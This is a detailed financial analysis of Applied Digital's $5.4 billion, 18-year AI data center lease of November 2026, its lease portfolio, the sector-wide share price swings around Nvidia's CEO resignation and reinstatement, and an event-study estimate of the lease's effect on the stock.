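# Applied Digital's share price rise after its $5.4 billion data center lease of November 2026

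## Applied Digital and its business of leasing AI data centers

Applied Digital is a Dallas company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence and leases them, for 15 years or more, to the firms that run the computers inside. It began in 2021 and trades on the Nasdaq as APLD. On November 23, 2026, it announced an 18-year lease, worth about $5.4 billion in rent, with a large technology company that it did not name. Its shares closed that day at $13.82, up just over 20% (Prior, 2026, *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*). Other AI infrastructure stocks also rose sharply, including some that had no lease to announce, so the share price alone is a poor guide to what the contract is worth.

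### From cryptocurrency miners to AI tenants

Applied Digital began by hosting cryptocurrency miners, which run specialized computers around the clock to earn newly issued coins. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners mostly need cheap power and somewhere to plug in. Applied Digital provided the powered sites, in North Dakota, and the miners brought the machines. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to the US securities regulator for the year to May 31, 2026, describes two remaining hosting sites, at Jamestown (106 MW) and Ellendale (180 MW). Only one mining customer is left, with about a year and a half remaining on its contract.

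Annual revenue rose from $8.6 million in the year ending May 2022 to $137 million two years later, but only to $144 million in the year ending May 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD)* (2026). None of this revenue was rent from an AI data center, because the company had not yet opened one.

Applied Digital kept the same division of labor when it moved into AI, and it still depended on access to power. In the 10-K, management argues that new capacity is limited mainly by power and grid connections, and that a developer has to secure both before demand arrives. The company had already searched for cheap electricity for cryptocurrency miners, so it knew roughly where to look. It lists IREN, TeraWulf, Cipher Digital, Hut 8 and Core Scientific among its competitors, all of which also came to AI from cryptocurrency. AI does require different buildings from mining,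 however. The chips are packed closely together and run hot enough to need liquid cooling, so Applied Digital builds halls specifically for them.

Applied Digital also rented out AI computing as a cloud service until May 2026, when it separated that business into a listed company called ChronoScale. It kept about 97% of ChronoScale's stock, so it still includes ChronoScale's revenue in its own accounts.

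### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

Under an AI lease, Applied Digital supplies the land, grid connection, building and cooling, and operates the site. The tenant supplies the servers and chips, and bears the risk that the chips become outdated before the lease ends.

Data center landlords lease space by critical IT load, which is the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), available to the tenant's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. A site needs more power than this from the grid. Polaris Forge 3, a campus in a northern state that the company has not named, will have 300 MW of critical IT load and about 430 MW of utility power, according to the lease announcement from Applied Digital (2026). The company uses both measures, sometimes in one document, so a quoted figure may be either one. In the headline of its April release, Applied Digital (2026) called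 another site, Delta Forge 1, a 430 MW campus, but the lease announced in that release covers 300 MW.

Applied Digital's tenants are either hyperscalers or neoclouds. A hyperscaler runs cloud and AI computing at the largest scale, as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle do. A neocloud is a newer, usually heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips as a cloud service, such as CoreWeave or Nebius. The difference is important because Applied Digital hopes to be collecting rent in the 2040s. It describes each of its hyperscaler tenants as investment grade, which means a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 or higher and signals a low risk of default.

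The company has not always distinguished between the two terms. In its October 2025 release, covered in Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*, it described the tenants of its first two campuses as "two of the world's largest hyperscalers", although one of them was CoreWeave.

### One tenant's leases, from signature to first rent

CoreWeave was the first tenant to sign, and its leases are the furthest along. On May 28, 2025, two Applied Digital subsidiaries each signed a lease with CoreWeave at Polaris Forge 1, the AI campus in Ellendale. Together the leases covered 250 MW, and the parent company guaranteed the subsidiaries' obligations. Each lease commits CoreWeave to a base term of 15 years, with the option to renew for up to three further periods of five years.

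Contracted revenue is the total rent due over the base term of a signed lease. It came to about $7 billion for the 250 MW. In August 2025, CoreWeave leased another 150 MW, bringing the total to 400 MW and about $11 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Contracted revenue is neither cash received nor profit. It counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due next month, and it doesn't subtract the cost of the building or the interest on the debt used to finance it.

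The sum is meaningful because the leases are take-or-pay, so the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity. Applied Digital also describes them as non-cancellable, meaning that a tenant that ended a lease for its own convenience would owe the full remaining value of the contract. Payment still depends on the tenant staying solvent and Applied Digital delivering the building, so Parameter, a financial news site, overstated the protection when it wrote that a later lease on these terms guarantees the company at least $5.2 billion. Prior quotes a warning from the annual report that tenants "may have the right to terminate" if construction is severely delayed.

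Construction comes next, and Applied Digital ordinarily collects no rent until it is finished. The company says a facility of 100 to 150 MW takes 12 to 18 months to build. Yet its first building for CoreWeave, of about 100 MW, was running in October 2025, about five months after the lease was signed, so work must have been well advanced before the signing. Applied Digital has continued to start building before it has a signed lease. It broke ground at Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota, in August 2025 and signed a tenant there in October. At Delta Forge 1, it broke ground three months before signing. At Harwood, at least, the company had already worked out key lease terms with a hyperscaler when construction began, according to CRN's *Applied Digital Sales Rise Amid AI Data Center Demand*.

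The halls open in stages, as each reaches the industry milestone "ready for service". CoreWeave's first rent came to $12 million in the quarter to November 30, 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Digital Corporation Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*. In the same quarter Applied Digital booked $73 million for tenant fit-out, the construction work that prepares a building for a particular tenant. Rent continues for 15 years, but fit-out revenue ends when the work is finished, so the company's total revenue greatly overstates its income from rent.

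Part of the second building was running by late July 2026. Prior (2026) reported in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Stock Surges* that the building's last 75 MW, in three halls of 25 MW each, were ready by early October. That completed the 250 MW about 16 months after signing. The third building, for the 150 MW that CoreWeave added in August 2025, should follow in 2027.

### The lease book

After those first leases, the company leased out four more campuses and then signed the November lease. The figures for the five named campuses come from the 10-K, and those for the November lease come from *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease* (Faisal, 2026).

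| Date | Campus | Critical IT load | Base-term contracted revenue | Tenant | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1 | 400 MW | $11.0 billion | CoreWeave, a neocloud | 2025 to 2027 |
| October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | $5.0 billion | Investment-grade hyperscaler | 2026 to 2027 |
| April 2026 | Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | Another investment-grade hyperscaler | 2027 to 2028 |
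| May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | $7.5 billion | Same hyperscaler as Delta Forge 1 | 2027 to 2028 |
| June 2026 | Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | $5.2 billion | Same hyperscaler as Delta Forge 1 | First half of 2028 |
| November 2026 | New 150 MW lease | 150 MW | $5.4 billion | Unnamed investment-grade hyperscaler | From first half of 2028 |
| **Total** | | **1,560 MW** | **$41.6 billion** | | |

The dollar total agrees with the company's claim of more than $41 billion. The megawatt total is less certain, because some press reports of the November lease put it at more than 1.6 gigawatts (GW), or 1,600 MW. Applied Digital counted 1,410 MW under signed leases in its 10-K and still reported about 1.41 GW with its October results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). Adding the November lease's 150 MW gives 1.56 GW.

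The larger number probably comes from another passage in the 10-K, where the company puts its capacity "contracted and operating or under construction" at about 1.5 GW. CRN described Polaris Forge 2 as two buildings of 150 MW each, and the tenant there has leased only 200 MW of the 300. Adding the unleased 100 MW to the 1,410 MW gives 1,510 MW, and the November lease brings the total to 1,660 MW. The company has not confirmed this explanation, but it matches the figures. For leased capacity, 1.56 GW is the better number.

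Applied Digital said in October that its leases, then worth about $36 billion, would bring in about $86 billion if the tenants exercised every renewal option, which for most of the campuses means staying for 30 years. No tenant has promised to do so, so the extra $50 billion is not contracted revenue.

Before November, the company had only three AI tenants across the campuses in the table. One hyperscaler leases Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, which made up $20.2 billion, or 56%, of the $36.2 billion then under contract. In *Will Applied Digital Fall on Q1 Earnings Tonight After Sinking 6% Intraday?*, Richmond (2026) also noted this concentration. CoreWeave accounted for another 30% of the total. It pays about $27.5 million per megawatt over the base term, slightly more than the roughly $25 million the hyperscalers pay. The higher rate may reflect CoreWeave's weaker credit,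 though differences between the sites could also explain it.

### How much was earning rent in autumn 2026

When Applied Digital announced the November lease, it was operating 250 MW of AI capacity, or 16% of the 1,560 MW it had leased out. All 250 MW were at Polaris Forge 1 and leased to CoreWeave. The hyperscalers accounted for nearly three quarters of the contracted revenue, but none of their buildings was operating yet.

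Even 250 MW is more than the accounts reflected by then. At the end of May, only about 100 MW was earning revenue. *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Fiscal Q1 2027 Revenue Surges* (Scott, 2026) reports that total revenue in the quarter to August 31, 2026 was $341.9 million, including $65.8 million from base rent and $183.5 million from fit-out. CoreWeave's contracts average about $1.8 million per megawatt per year, so that rent corresponds to roughly 144 MW generating rent for the whole quarter. This is consistent with capacity in service rising from 100 MW to 175 MW over the summer. The last 75 MW came into service too late to contribute to that quarter.

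Executives said on the October earnings call that they expected to put more than 600 MW into service over the following twelve months, up from 250 MW in the previous twelve, and to have 300 MW running in North Dakota by the end of 2026. If they keep to that pace, rent will grow quickly, but from a small base. The company's quarterly report of October 7, which predates the November lease, includes a schedule of the minimum payments that tenants owe. According to Prior, these total $35.7 billion, of which $468 million is due by the end of May 2027, $1.58 billion in the year after that and $2.36 billion in the year to May 2029. About three quarters of the total, $26.6 billion, is not due until after May 2031. The November lease adds $5.4 billion but should bring in no rent before the first half of 2028, the earliest that delivery will start.

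## How Applied Digital and other AI infrastructure stocks moved in November 2026

Applied Digital's share price fell by more than half between early October and November 20, even though its lease book, about $36.2 billion at the start of that period, was no smaller at the end. The new lease came at the end of this decline, on the same morning as news from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that lifted most of the sector.

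| Date (2026) | Share price | Time of price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7 | $23.89 | 1:55 p.m. | Quarterly results due that evening |
| October 19 | $19.30 | Close | One-day rebound of 6.9% |
| October 26 | $17.83 | Close | |
| October 27 | $19.51 | Late trading | One-day rise of 9.4% |
| November 5 | $14.04 | 2:40 p.m. | Market-wide sell-off |
| November 17 | About $14.20 | Close | Five days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned |
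| November 19 | About $13.98 | Close | |
| November 20 | $11.49 | Close | Sell-off in AI infrastructure stocks |
| November 23 | $14.44 | About 10:40 a.m. | Lease announced, Nvidia's chief executive reinstated |
| November 23 | $13.82 | Close | |
| November 24 | $12.22 | Close | AI infrastructure stocks fall back |

The two prices marked "about" are worked back from later prices and percentage changes.

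### Most of the slide came before Nvidia lost its chief executive

Applied Digital's shares ended 2025 at $24.52 (Moadel, *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month*, 2026). On the afternoon of October 7 they were still near that level, at $23.89, which valued the company at $7.2 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Applied Digital (APLD) Drops 5.7% Ahead of Earnings Tonight*, 2026). The company's revenue then beat expectations, but the shares lost about a quarter of their value over the next seven trading days.

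Applied Digital's shares fell unevenly. On October 19, they rose more than any of the other 385 or so stocks tracked in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital Led the Market on October 19, Closing Up 6.93%* (2026). They lost that gain within a week, then regained it in one day, October 27, on lighter trading than usual, according to Walen's *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Shares Climb 9.4%* (2026).

Swings like these are common for Applied Digital's stock. In *Why Is Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Soaring Today* (2026), published in mid-September, StockStory counted 98 moves larger than 5% over the previous year, or about two trading days in every five. The biggest move StockStory had covered was a 24% gain in about February, which it attributed to a rebound in the main stock indices. Applied Digital signed no AI lease that month, yet the gain was larger than the one on November 23.

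On October 30, investors were worried about how long hyperscalers, the largest technology companies, would keep buying AI capacity at the current rate. Those companies account for most of Applied Digital's contracted revenue. Bitcoin miners and data center companies rallied on Monday, November 2, but the rally did not last. On November 5, Applied Digital opened at $15.97 and had fallen 12% by 2:40 p.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.1% Today* (2026). The same page listed the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, as down 5.7%.

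IREN, which now sells AI computing, reported a quarterly net loss of $263 million that day on revenue of $228 million. Its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, told investors, "Capital markets have become more selective in the last few weeks." He said investors' questions had shifted from the size of a contract to whether a company could deliver, finance and profit from it. *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026) quotes the remarks. If Roberts was right, a large new lease would have raised a company's share price less in November than in the summer, because it shows only that the contract is large.

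Applied Digital's share price fell $12.40 between October 7 and the close on November 20. About four fifths of that drop, $9.85, had happened by the afternoon of November 5, a week before Nvidia's chief executive resigned, so his resignation can't be the main reason for the drop.

### From Huang's resignation to the sell-off of November 20

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on November 12. Chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). On November 17, board chairman Harvey Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to bring Huang back. The board had hired a search firm to find a permanent successor, according to Hong's *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (2026).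 Investors who believed Jones had no reason to expect the board to reinstate Huang six days later.

Data center stocks fell again in mid-November. Prior (2026), in *AI Data Center Stocks Crater On Nebius Outlook And Nvidia Uncertainty*, attributed the fall to the outlook given by the neocloud Nebius and to uncertainty at Nvidia. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Applied Digital closed at about $14.20 on November 17, slightly above its price on the afternoon of November 5, though it may have risen and fallen in between.

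Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia contributed to a fall that took the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq into correction, at least 10% below their recent highs, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated*. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since its peak.

Applied Digital's worst day was Friday, November 20. The shares opened at $13.30, down about 5%, and reached $11.60 by 12:20 p.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.8% Today* (2026). They closed at $11.49, down 17.8%. IREN fell 18.0% that day, Cipher Digital fell 16.1%, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.63%.

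These three companies have different tenants, contracts and debts, but their losses were within two percentage points of one another, so investors were evidently selling them as a group. In a headline from around the same time, 24/7 Wall St. linked weak AI and data center stocks to disappointing earnings at cloud companies. That is consistent with a group selloff, but a headline is weak evidence for the cause of an 18% fall.

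Applied Digital's market value was roughly $3.5 billion at Friday's close, less than half its value on October 7. Before trading resumed, Elon Musk warned that the AI industry's "cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year", and President Trump wrote on Sunday that he hoped Nvidia's board would rehire Huang.

### November 23 by the clock

Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement as CEO at 8:55 a.m. New York time, 35 minutes before the stock market opened, according to a listing in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). Holt's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately* (2026) appeared at 9:16, which is consistent with that time. Nvidia said the board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang with immediate effect, after discussions with him and input from senior US government officials. Kress gave up the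 interim post and remained chief financial officer. The board's own investigation was to continue.

Nvidia was up more than 25% before the market opened. At 9:35, five minutes after the open, it was trading above $158, compared with about $125.50 on Friday. The Nasdaq Composite was up 6% and the S&P 500 was up 4% at that time, according to Bomey. Both indices closed near those levels, so most of the broader market's gain had come by 9:35.

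The time of the lease announcement is known less exactly. The news was public by 10:03, when Seyfferth (2026) published a German-language report, *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar*. Applied Digital must have released it earlier, possibly before the market opened. If so, the opening price reflected both announcements, and even a record of every trade that morning could not separate their effects. If the company released the news after the 9:30 open, comparing prices just before and after the release would show how traders reacted to the lease alone.

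Applied Digital was up 23% shortly after 10:00, according to Seyfferth's headline. By about 10:40 the stock was at $14.44, up $2.95 or 25.65%, according to International Business Times' *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%* (2026). Investors had by then traded nearly 14 million shares in a little over an hour, about 60% of the late-October full-day average of 23 million.

The 26% gain in that headline was close to Applied Digital's highest reported that day. The stock closed at $13.82, up 20.3%, after losing about a fifth of the gain it had shown at 10:40 a.m. At noon the Nasdaq 100 was up 6.8% and the S&P 500 nearly 5%, and both were still rising, but they later eased. Some AI companies fell well below their opening prices. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was 6.6% below its opening price at 2:40 p.m.

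Several companies that had no such lease to announce rose more than Applied Digital. The five biggest gainers in 24/7 Wall St.'s closing list were Nvidia (31.1%), IREN (23.5%), Astera Labs (23.2%), CoreWeave (22.4%) and Dell (20.9%). Astera Labs makes chips that connect data center hardware, and Dell builds AI servers. Applied Digital had topped the outlet's list in October with a rise of 6.9%. It rose three times as much on November 23, when it announced the $5.4 billion lease, but was not in the top five.

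The indices rose much less. The Nasdaq 100 gained 6.06%, the S&P 500 gained 4.3%, and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, gained 2.9%. But a one-day gain of 4.3% is exceptional for the S&P 500, and any volatile technology stock would probably have risen sharply with it. How much of Applied Digital's 20.3% gain can be attributed to the lease depends on which of these companies and indices are the fairest comparison.

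### The reversal on November 24

On Monday, Glen Smith, chief investment officer of GDS Wealth Management, wrote that stocks had probably hit bottom. By midday on Tuesday, IREN had fallen 15%, CoreWeave 14%, Nebius 13% and Nvidia 8%. Applied Digital closed the day down 11.6% at $12.22.

The table shows how much of Monday's gain each stock still had on Tuesday afternoon. Friday's prices, except Applied Digital's, are calculated from Monday's closing prices and percentage gains.

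| | Friday close | Monday close | Tuesday, about 3 p.m. | Share of Monday's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | $11.49 | $13.82 | $12.28 | 34% |
| IREN | $11.82 | $14.60 | $12.86 | 37% |
| CoreWeave | $39.53 | $48.38 | $42.32 | 32% |
| Nvidia | $125.50 | $164.50 | About $151 (midday) | About 66% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 25,237 | 26,767 | 26,166 | 61% |

On Tuesday, investors still valued Nvidia considerably more highly because of Huang's return, but the three infrastructure companies had lost most of their gains. Applied Digital was the only one of the three with a new 18-year lease, and that lease was as good as it had been on Monday, but its shares kept no more of their gain than the others did.

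Moadel thought the falls looked like profit-taking after a sharp one-day bounce, but also mentioned worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran. Profit-taking fits better, because worries about rates would normally hurt smaller companies too, and the Russell 2000 was up 0.5% that afternoon while the Nasdaq 100 was down 2.4%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has fewer technology companies, also rose. Tuesday's selling was concentrated in the stocks that had jumped the day before.

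In the week from November 17 to 24, which included the lease announcement, Applied Digital's shares fell 14% and CoreWeave's fell 15%, according to Scott. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reportedly yielded close to 18% on November 25. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns if the borrower pays in full, and buyers demand 18% only when they seriously doubt that it will.

### Why a chipmaker's chief executive could move data center landlords

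Applied Digital's leases don't depend on who runs Nvidia, so CoreWeave and the hyperscalers owed the same rent under Huang as under Kress. A change of leadership at Nvidia could still affect investors' expectations about future leases, the tenants' ability to pay, or Applied Digital's borrowing terms. It could also prompt buying that had little to do with any company's prospects.

Reporters most readily attributed the rally to shared expectations of AI spending. Companies that buy Nvidia's chips need powered buildings to put them in, so investors who expect more chip sales should also expect more demand for data centers. Moadel wrote that Huang's return revived hopes that AI spending would continue. The breadth of the rally supports this explanation, since Dell's servers, Astera's connecting chips and CoreWeave's cloud all depend on the same spending. But nobody reported that a hyperscaler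 had changed its budget that morning, and Nvidia's customers needed chips as much on Friday as on Monday. The link between the two sets of stocks is well documented, but it is a journalist's interpretation, although a reasonable one, that investors bought because they had raised their forecasts of AI spending.

There is better evidence for **access to credit**, at least at CoreWeave. Moadel reported that CoreWeave's bonds jumped along with its shares on the Nvidia news. Bondholders receive fixed payments and gain nothing extra if the company grows faster than expected, so when a deeply discounted bond jumps in a day, buyers have usually become more confident of repayment or more willing to take risks in general. Either would help Applied Digital, because CoreWeave was the only AI tenant paying it rent in November and it still had to borrow to build most of its other campuses. However, any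 effect on Applied Digital's own borrowing costs is inferred from CoreWeave's bonds, and any relief was small or brief, since those bonds yielded about 18% two days later.

**Leverage**, the use of borrowed money, makes a company's share price move more when investors change their estimate of what the business is worth. International Business Times put Applied Digital's total debt at 124.2% of its market value. That is about $124 of debt for every $100 of shares, which together valued the business at $224. Because lenders are owed a fixed amount, any change in that value goes to the shareholders. If investors decide the business is worth 9% more, or about $20, the shares rise by about 20%, and a 9% cut lowers them by the same percentage.

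The companies' debts are documented and the arithmetic is simple, so leverage must have contributed to the falls of November 20 and 24 and to the rise between them. The example overstates the effect if the debt trades below its face value, because lenders then share in any recovery, as CoreWeave's bondholders did. Leverage also doesn't explain why some stocks moved more than others. On November 24, IREN was falling more than CoreWeave, although Moadel described IREN as the company with the least debt in its group. IREN had not yet funded about $6 billion of its planned spending. Investors may have cared more about the money a company still had to raise than about what it already owed, which would be bad for Applied Digital too.

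Funds that hold the whole group could have produced similar moves without anyone studying the individual companies. When money flows into a fund that tracks AI infrastructure stocks, the fund buys all of them, including those with no news. Hedge funds that trade baskets of related stocks have much the same effect. In a podcast that 24/7 Wall St. listed on November 23, a commentator named Coronado blamed the earlier slide on momentum trading, in which investors sell what is already falling, and passive flows, in which funds buy or sell in line with an index. That is an opinion about the slide, and showing that the same thing happened in reverse on November 23 would require fund flow figures for that day. Similar gains across the group are weak evidence of fund buying, because shared expectations would produce them too.

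**Short covering** is an even more speculative explanation. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price jumps instead, some buy back quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Conditions on November 23 were right for this, because the stocks had just fallen by as much as 18% in a day and the Nvidia news came as a surprise while the market was closed. Forced buying would also help to explain why so much of the gain vanished on Tuesday, since short sellers stop buying once they have closed their positions, but profit-taking explains that equally well. US exchanges publish the number of shares sold short only twice a month, so the official figures can't isolate one morning's trading.

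Investors also discussed a political explanation that day. Trump said that he had persuaded the board to bring Huang back, and a panel on the TV program *Halftime Report* debated whether this amounted to a "presidential put" on AI stocks, according to 24/7 Wall St. A put is a contract that protects its owner against a fall in price. By this reasoning, AI stocks are less risky to own if Washington will step in when they slump, and the most fragile companies gain the most. There is no sign of how many people bought shares for this reason. Applied Digital fell more than 11% the next day, although anyone who believed in such a guarantee had little reason to sell.

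## How much of the rise the lease can explain

Closing prices do not show that the lease lifted Applied Digital's shares beyond the general rally of November 23. But such comparisons have a wide margin of error, so the lease may still have added several percent to the share price.

### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how far the share would have moved without the news and subtract that from the actual move. The remainder is the abnormal return. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual version, called the market model:

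$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the return of a broad stock index. Beta (β) is the percentage the share usually moves when the index moves 1%, and alpha (α) is its average return when the index is flat. A share with a beta of 2 and an alpha of zero should rise 6% when the index rises 3%. If it rises 10%, its abnormal return is 4 percentage points.

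Researchers estimate alpha and beta from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, so that the event itself doesn't distort their estimate of a normal day. They often measure the reaction over two days, in case the news came out after the market closed. Alpha is tiny beside a one-day move of 20%, so the calculations below set it to zero.

Event studies work best on many events at once. MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies, 189 of them better than expected. On the day of the good news, the abnormal return averaged 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The error is that small only because it applies to an average. For a single announcement it would be about 1.4 points (0.104 × √189), more than the average gain. MacKinlay warns that tests with one event "are not likely to be useful".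 The November lease is one event, and Applied Digital's shares are far more volatile than those in the example.

### Two estimates for November 23

The simplest estimate uses similar companies instead of an index. IREN rose 23.5% and CoreWeave 22.4%, an average of 23.0%. Applied Digital rose 20.3%, so its abnormal return was −2.7 percentage points.

An estimate based on the index gives nearly the same answer. On Friday, November 20, when Applied Digital announced no lease, its shares fell 17.8% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.63%, a ratio of 3.84. Multiplying Monday's index gain of 6.06% by that ratio gives a predicted rise of 23.3% and an abnormal return of −3.0 percentage points.

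Whether Applied Digital rose more than the other two companies' average can depend on when the gains are measured. At about 10:40 a.m. it was up 25.65%, 2.7 percentage points more than their average gain at the close, but this compares a morning price with closing prices.

Extending the window to Tuesday afternoon brings the result closer to zero. At the 3 p.m. prices Moadel reported, Applied Digital was 6.9% above Friday's close, IREN 8.8% and CoreWeave 7.1%. Applied Digital's abnormal return over the two days was therefore about −1 percentage point.

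### Why the index is a poor yardstick

The ratio of 3.84 comes from a single day, and the ratio was much higher on two other days. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Falls 12.5% Today* (2026), Applied Digital fell 11.6% on November 24 and the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.11%, which gives a ratio of 5.5. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Jumps 12.1% Today* (2026), the shares rose about 8% during trading on November 30 and the index gained 1.20%. That gives a ratio of almost 7, which would have predicted a 41% gain on November 23. The ratio becomes meaningless when the index barely moves, because news about the AI sector then dominates.

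The betas that financial websites publish for the stock also vary. Google's summary page listed 5.72 on one day in autumn 2026 and 5.99 on another, and iO Charts listed 7.06 in December 2025. Betas like these usually come from comparing several years of the stock's monthly returns with those of the S&P 500. Multiplying them by the index's 4.30% gain on November 23 gives predicted rises of 25% to 30%.

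These betas are almost certainly too high for daily moves. Beta equals the correlation between the share and the index, multiplied by the share's volatility and divided by the index's. Equibles' *APLD · Applied Digital Corp* put the share's volatility over the previous year at 104% on November 13, or about 6.5% a day. It listed the VIX, which measures the volatility that options traders expect in the S&P 500, at 19.3, or about 1.2% a day. On these rough figures, the share was about 5.4 times as volatile as the index, so its beta could reach 5.4 only if the two were perfectly correlated.

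An assumed correlation of 0.6 gives a beta of about 3.25, a predicted rise of 14.0% on November 23, and an abnormal return of +6.3 points. The lease can't explain all of that, however. If IREN and CoreWeave had the same beta, their abnormal returns would be +9.5 and +8.4 points, and neither had a new lease. The abnormal return in an index model includes the effect of anything that lifts AI stocks more than the wider market, which on November 23 included the Nvidia news.

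| Yardstick | Predicted rise | Abnormal return at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Average of IREN and CoreWeave | 23.0% | −2.7 points |
| Nasdaq 100, using Friday's ratio of 3.84 | 23.3% | −3.0 points |
| S&P 500, published betas of 5.72 to 7.06 | 24.6% to 30.4% | −4.3 to −10.1 points |
| S&P 500, assumed beta of 3.25 | 14.0% | +6.3 points |
| S&P 500, beta of 1 | 4.3% | +16.0 points |

The last row subtracts the index's gain, a shortcut that MacKinlay recommends only when there is no earlier period to estimate beta from. MacKinlay also finds that adding an industry index usually improves the results very little, but helps most when the companies studied all belong to one industry, so the comparison with IREN and CoreWeave is the most useful row in the table.

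### How large the margin of error is

Applied Digital's share price often moves sharply without a new lease. The company announced no AI lease between November 4, 2025 and February 2, 2026, yet the closing prices in Stock Alarm's *Applied Digital Corporation* show eight daily moves of more than 10% in that period, including a 17.5% fall on December 15 and an 18.0% rise on January 9.

An even closer parallel came a few days later. The shares fell 14.1% on February 4 and 11.7% on February 5, then rose 25.5% on February 6, according to the price history in Fusion Media's *Applied Digital Corp (APLD)*. This was the February rebound that StockStory covered, and it followed a steep fall, as the gain of November 23 did.

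Applied Digital's stock is volatile even in its quieter periods. From September 1 to October 7, 2026, the closing prices in YCharts' *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)* give a standard deviation of 4.6% for daily returns, compared with 6.5% over the full year. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, about 95% of them would fall within two standard deviations of the average, which is about 9 percentage points either way using the lower figure and 13 using the higher one.

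Comparing the share with similar companies removes some of this noise. If its correlation with the average of IREN and CoreWeave is 0.8, which is a guess, the standard deviation of what remains is 6.5 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 3.9 points. The margin of error is then about 8 points, which puts the range around the estimate of −2.7 at about −10 to +5. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave a margin of nearly 6 points.

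A regression would add some error because beta is only an estimate, and a mistake in beta matters more when the index moves unusually far. With 120 days of data and an index that normally moves 1.2% a day, the S&P 500's 4.3% gain would widen the margin of error by about 6%. A longer estimation period would reduce this extra error but not the share's own volatility.

Recent trading also suggests that a gap of 2.7 points is ordinary, because Applied Digital had slightly larger gaps on two days when it had no lease news. On November 20, IREN fell 18.0% and CoreWeave 12.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Falls to a One-Year Low as AI Infrastructure Sells Off* (2026). Applied Digital fell 2.8 points more than their average. During trading on November 30, it rose 2.9 points less than their average.

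### Whether IREN and CoreWeave are the right comparison

The comparison assumes that, without the lease, Applied Digital would have risen as much as IREN and CoreWeave. It might well have risen less, because those companies sell computing and buy Nvidia's chips to provide it, whereas Applied Digital's AI tenants bring their own. On November 30 it gained about 73% as much as the other two. If that is its usual share of their gains, it would have risen about 17% on November 23 without the lease, and the lease would account for the remaining 3 points or so. But on November 20 it fell 1.19 times as much as their average, and scaling by that day's moves instead gives an abnormal return of −7 points.

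The lease seems to explain more of the rise when Applied Digital is compared with Cipher Digital. Cipher's shares closed at $5.44 on Friday. By 11:40 a.m. on Tuesday they had lost all of Monday's gain and were at $5.33, 2% below Friday's close. Applied Digital ended Tuesday 6.4% above its Friday close. The gap of about 8 points is probably too large, because IREN and CoreWeave recovered a little on Tuesday afternoon and Cipher may have too. Still, if Cipher is the better match, the lease may have added several percent to Applied Digital's share price.

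Adding or removing one company can change the sign of the result, because the comparison group has only two and their share prices moved very differently. In the month to November 24, IREN fell 48% and CoreWeave fell 22%, according to Moadel, while Applied Digital fell 33%.

The lease may also have affected the comparison companies' share prices. If investors took it as evidence that hyperscalers still wanted capacity, it would have raised IREN's and CoreWeave's shares too, and subtracting their gains would remove part of the lease's effect. This spillover was probably small, because another company's 150 MW lease is an unlikely reason for Dell and Astera Labs to rise more than 20%. Nvidia's announcement explains their gains much better. The lease could equally have hurt competitors that wanted the same tenant, which would make Applied Digital's rise look larger by comparison.

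### Which news moved the shares first

Applied Digital's shares were already rising before Nvidia's announcement. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported at 21:08 Beijing time (8:08 a.m. in New York) that the gain had widened to 15% (*数据中心基础设施企业Applied Digital股价涨幅扩大至15%*, 2026). This was 47 minutes before the time stamp on Nvidia's release. Applied Digital had therefore probably announced the lease by then, and the timing of the gain is the best evidence that the lease moved the price.

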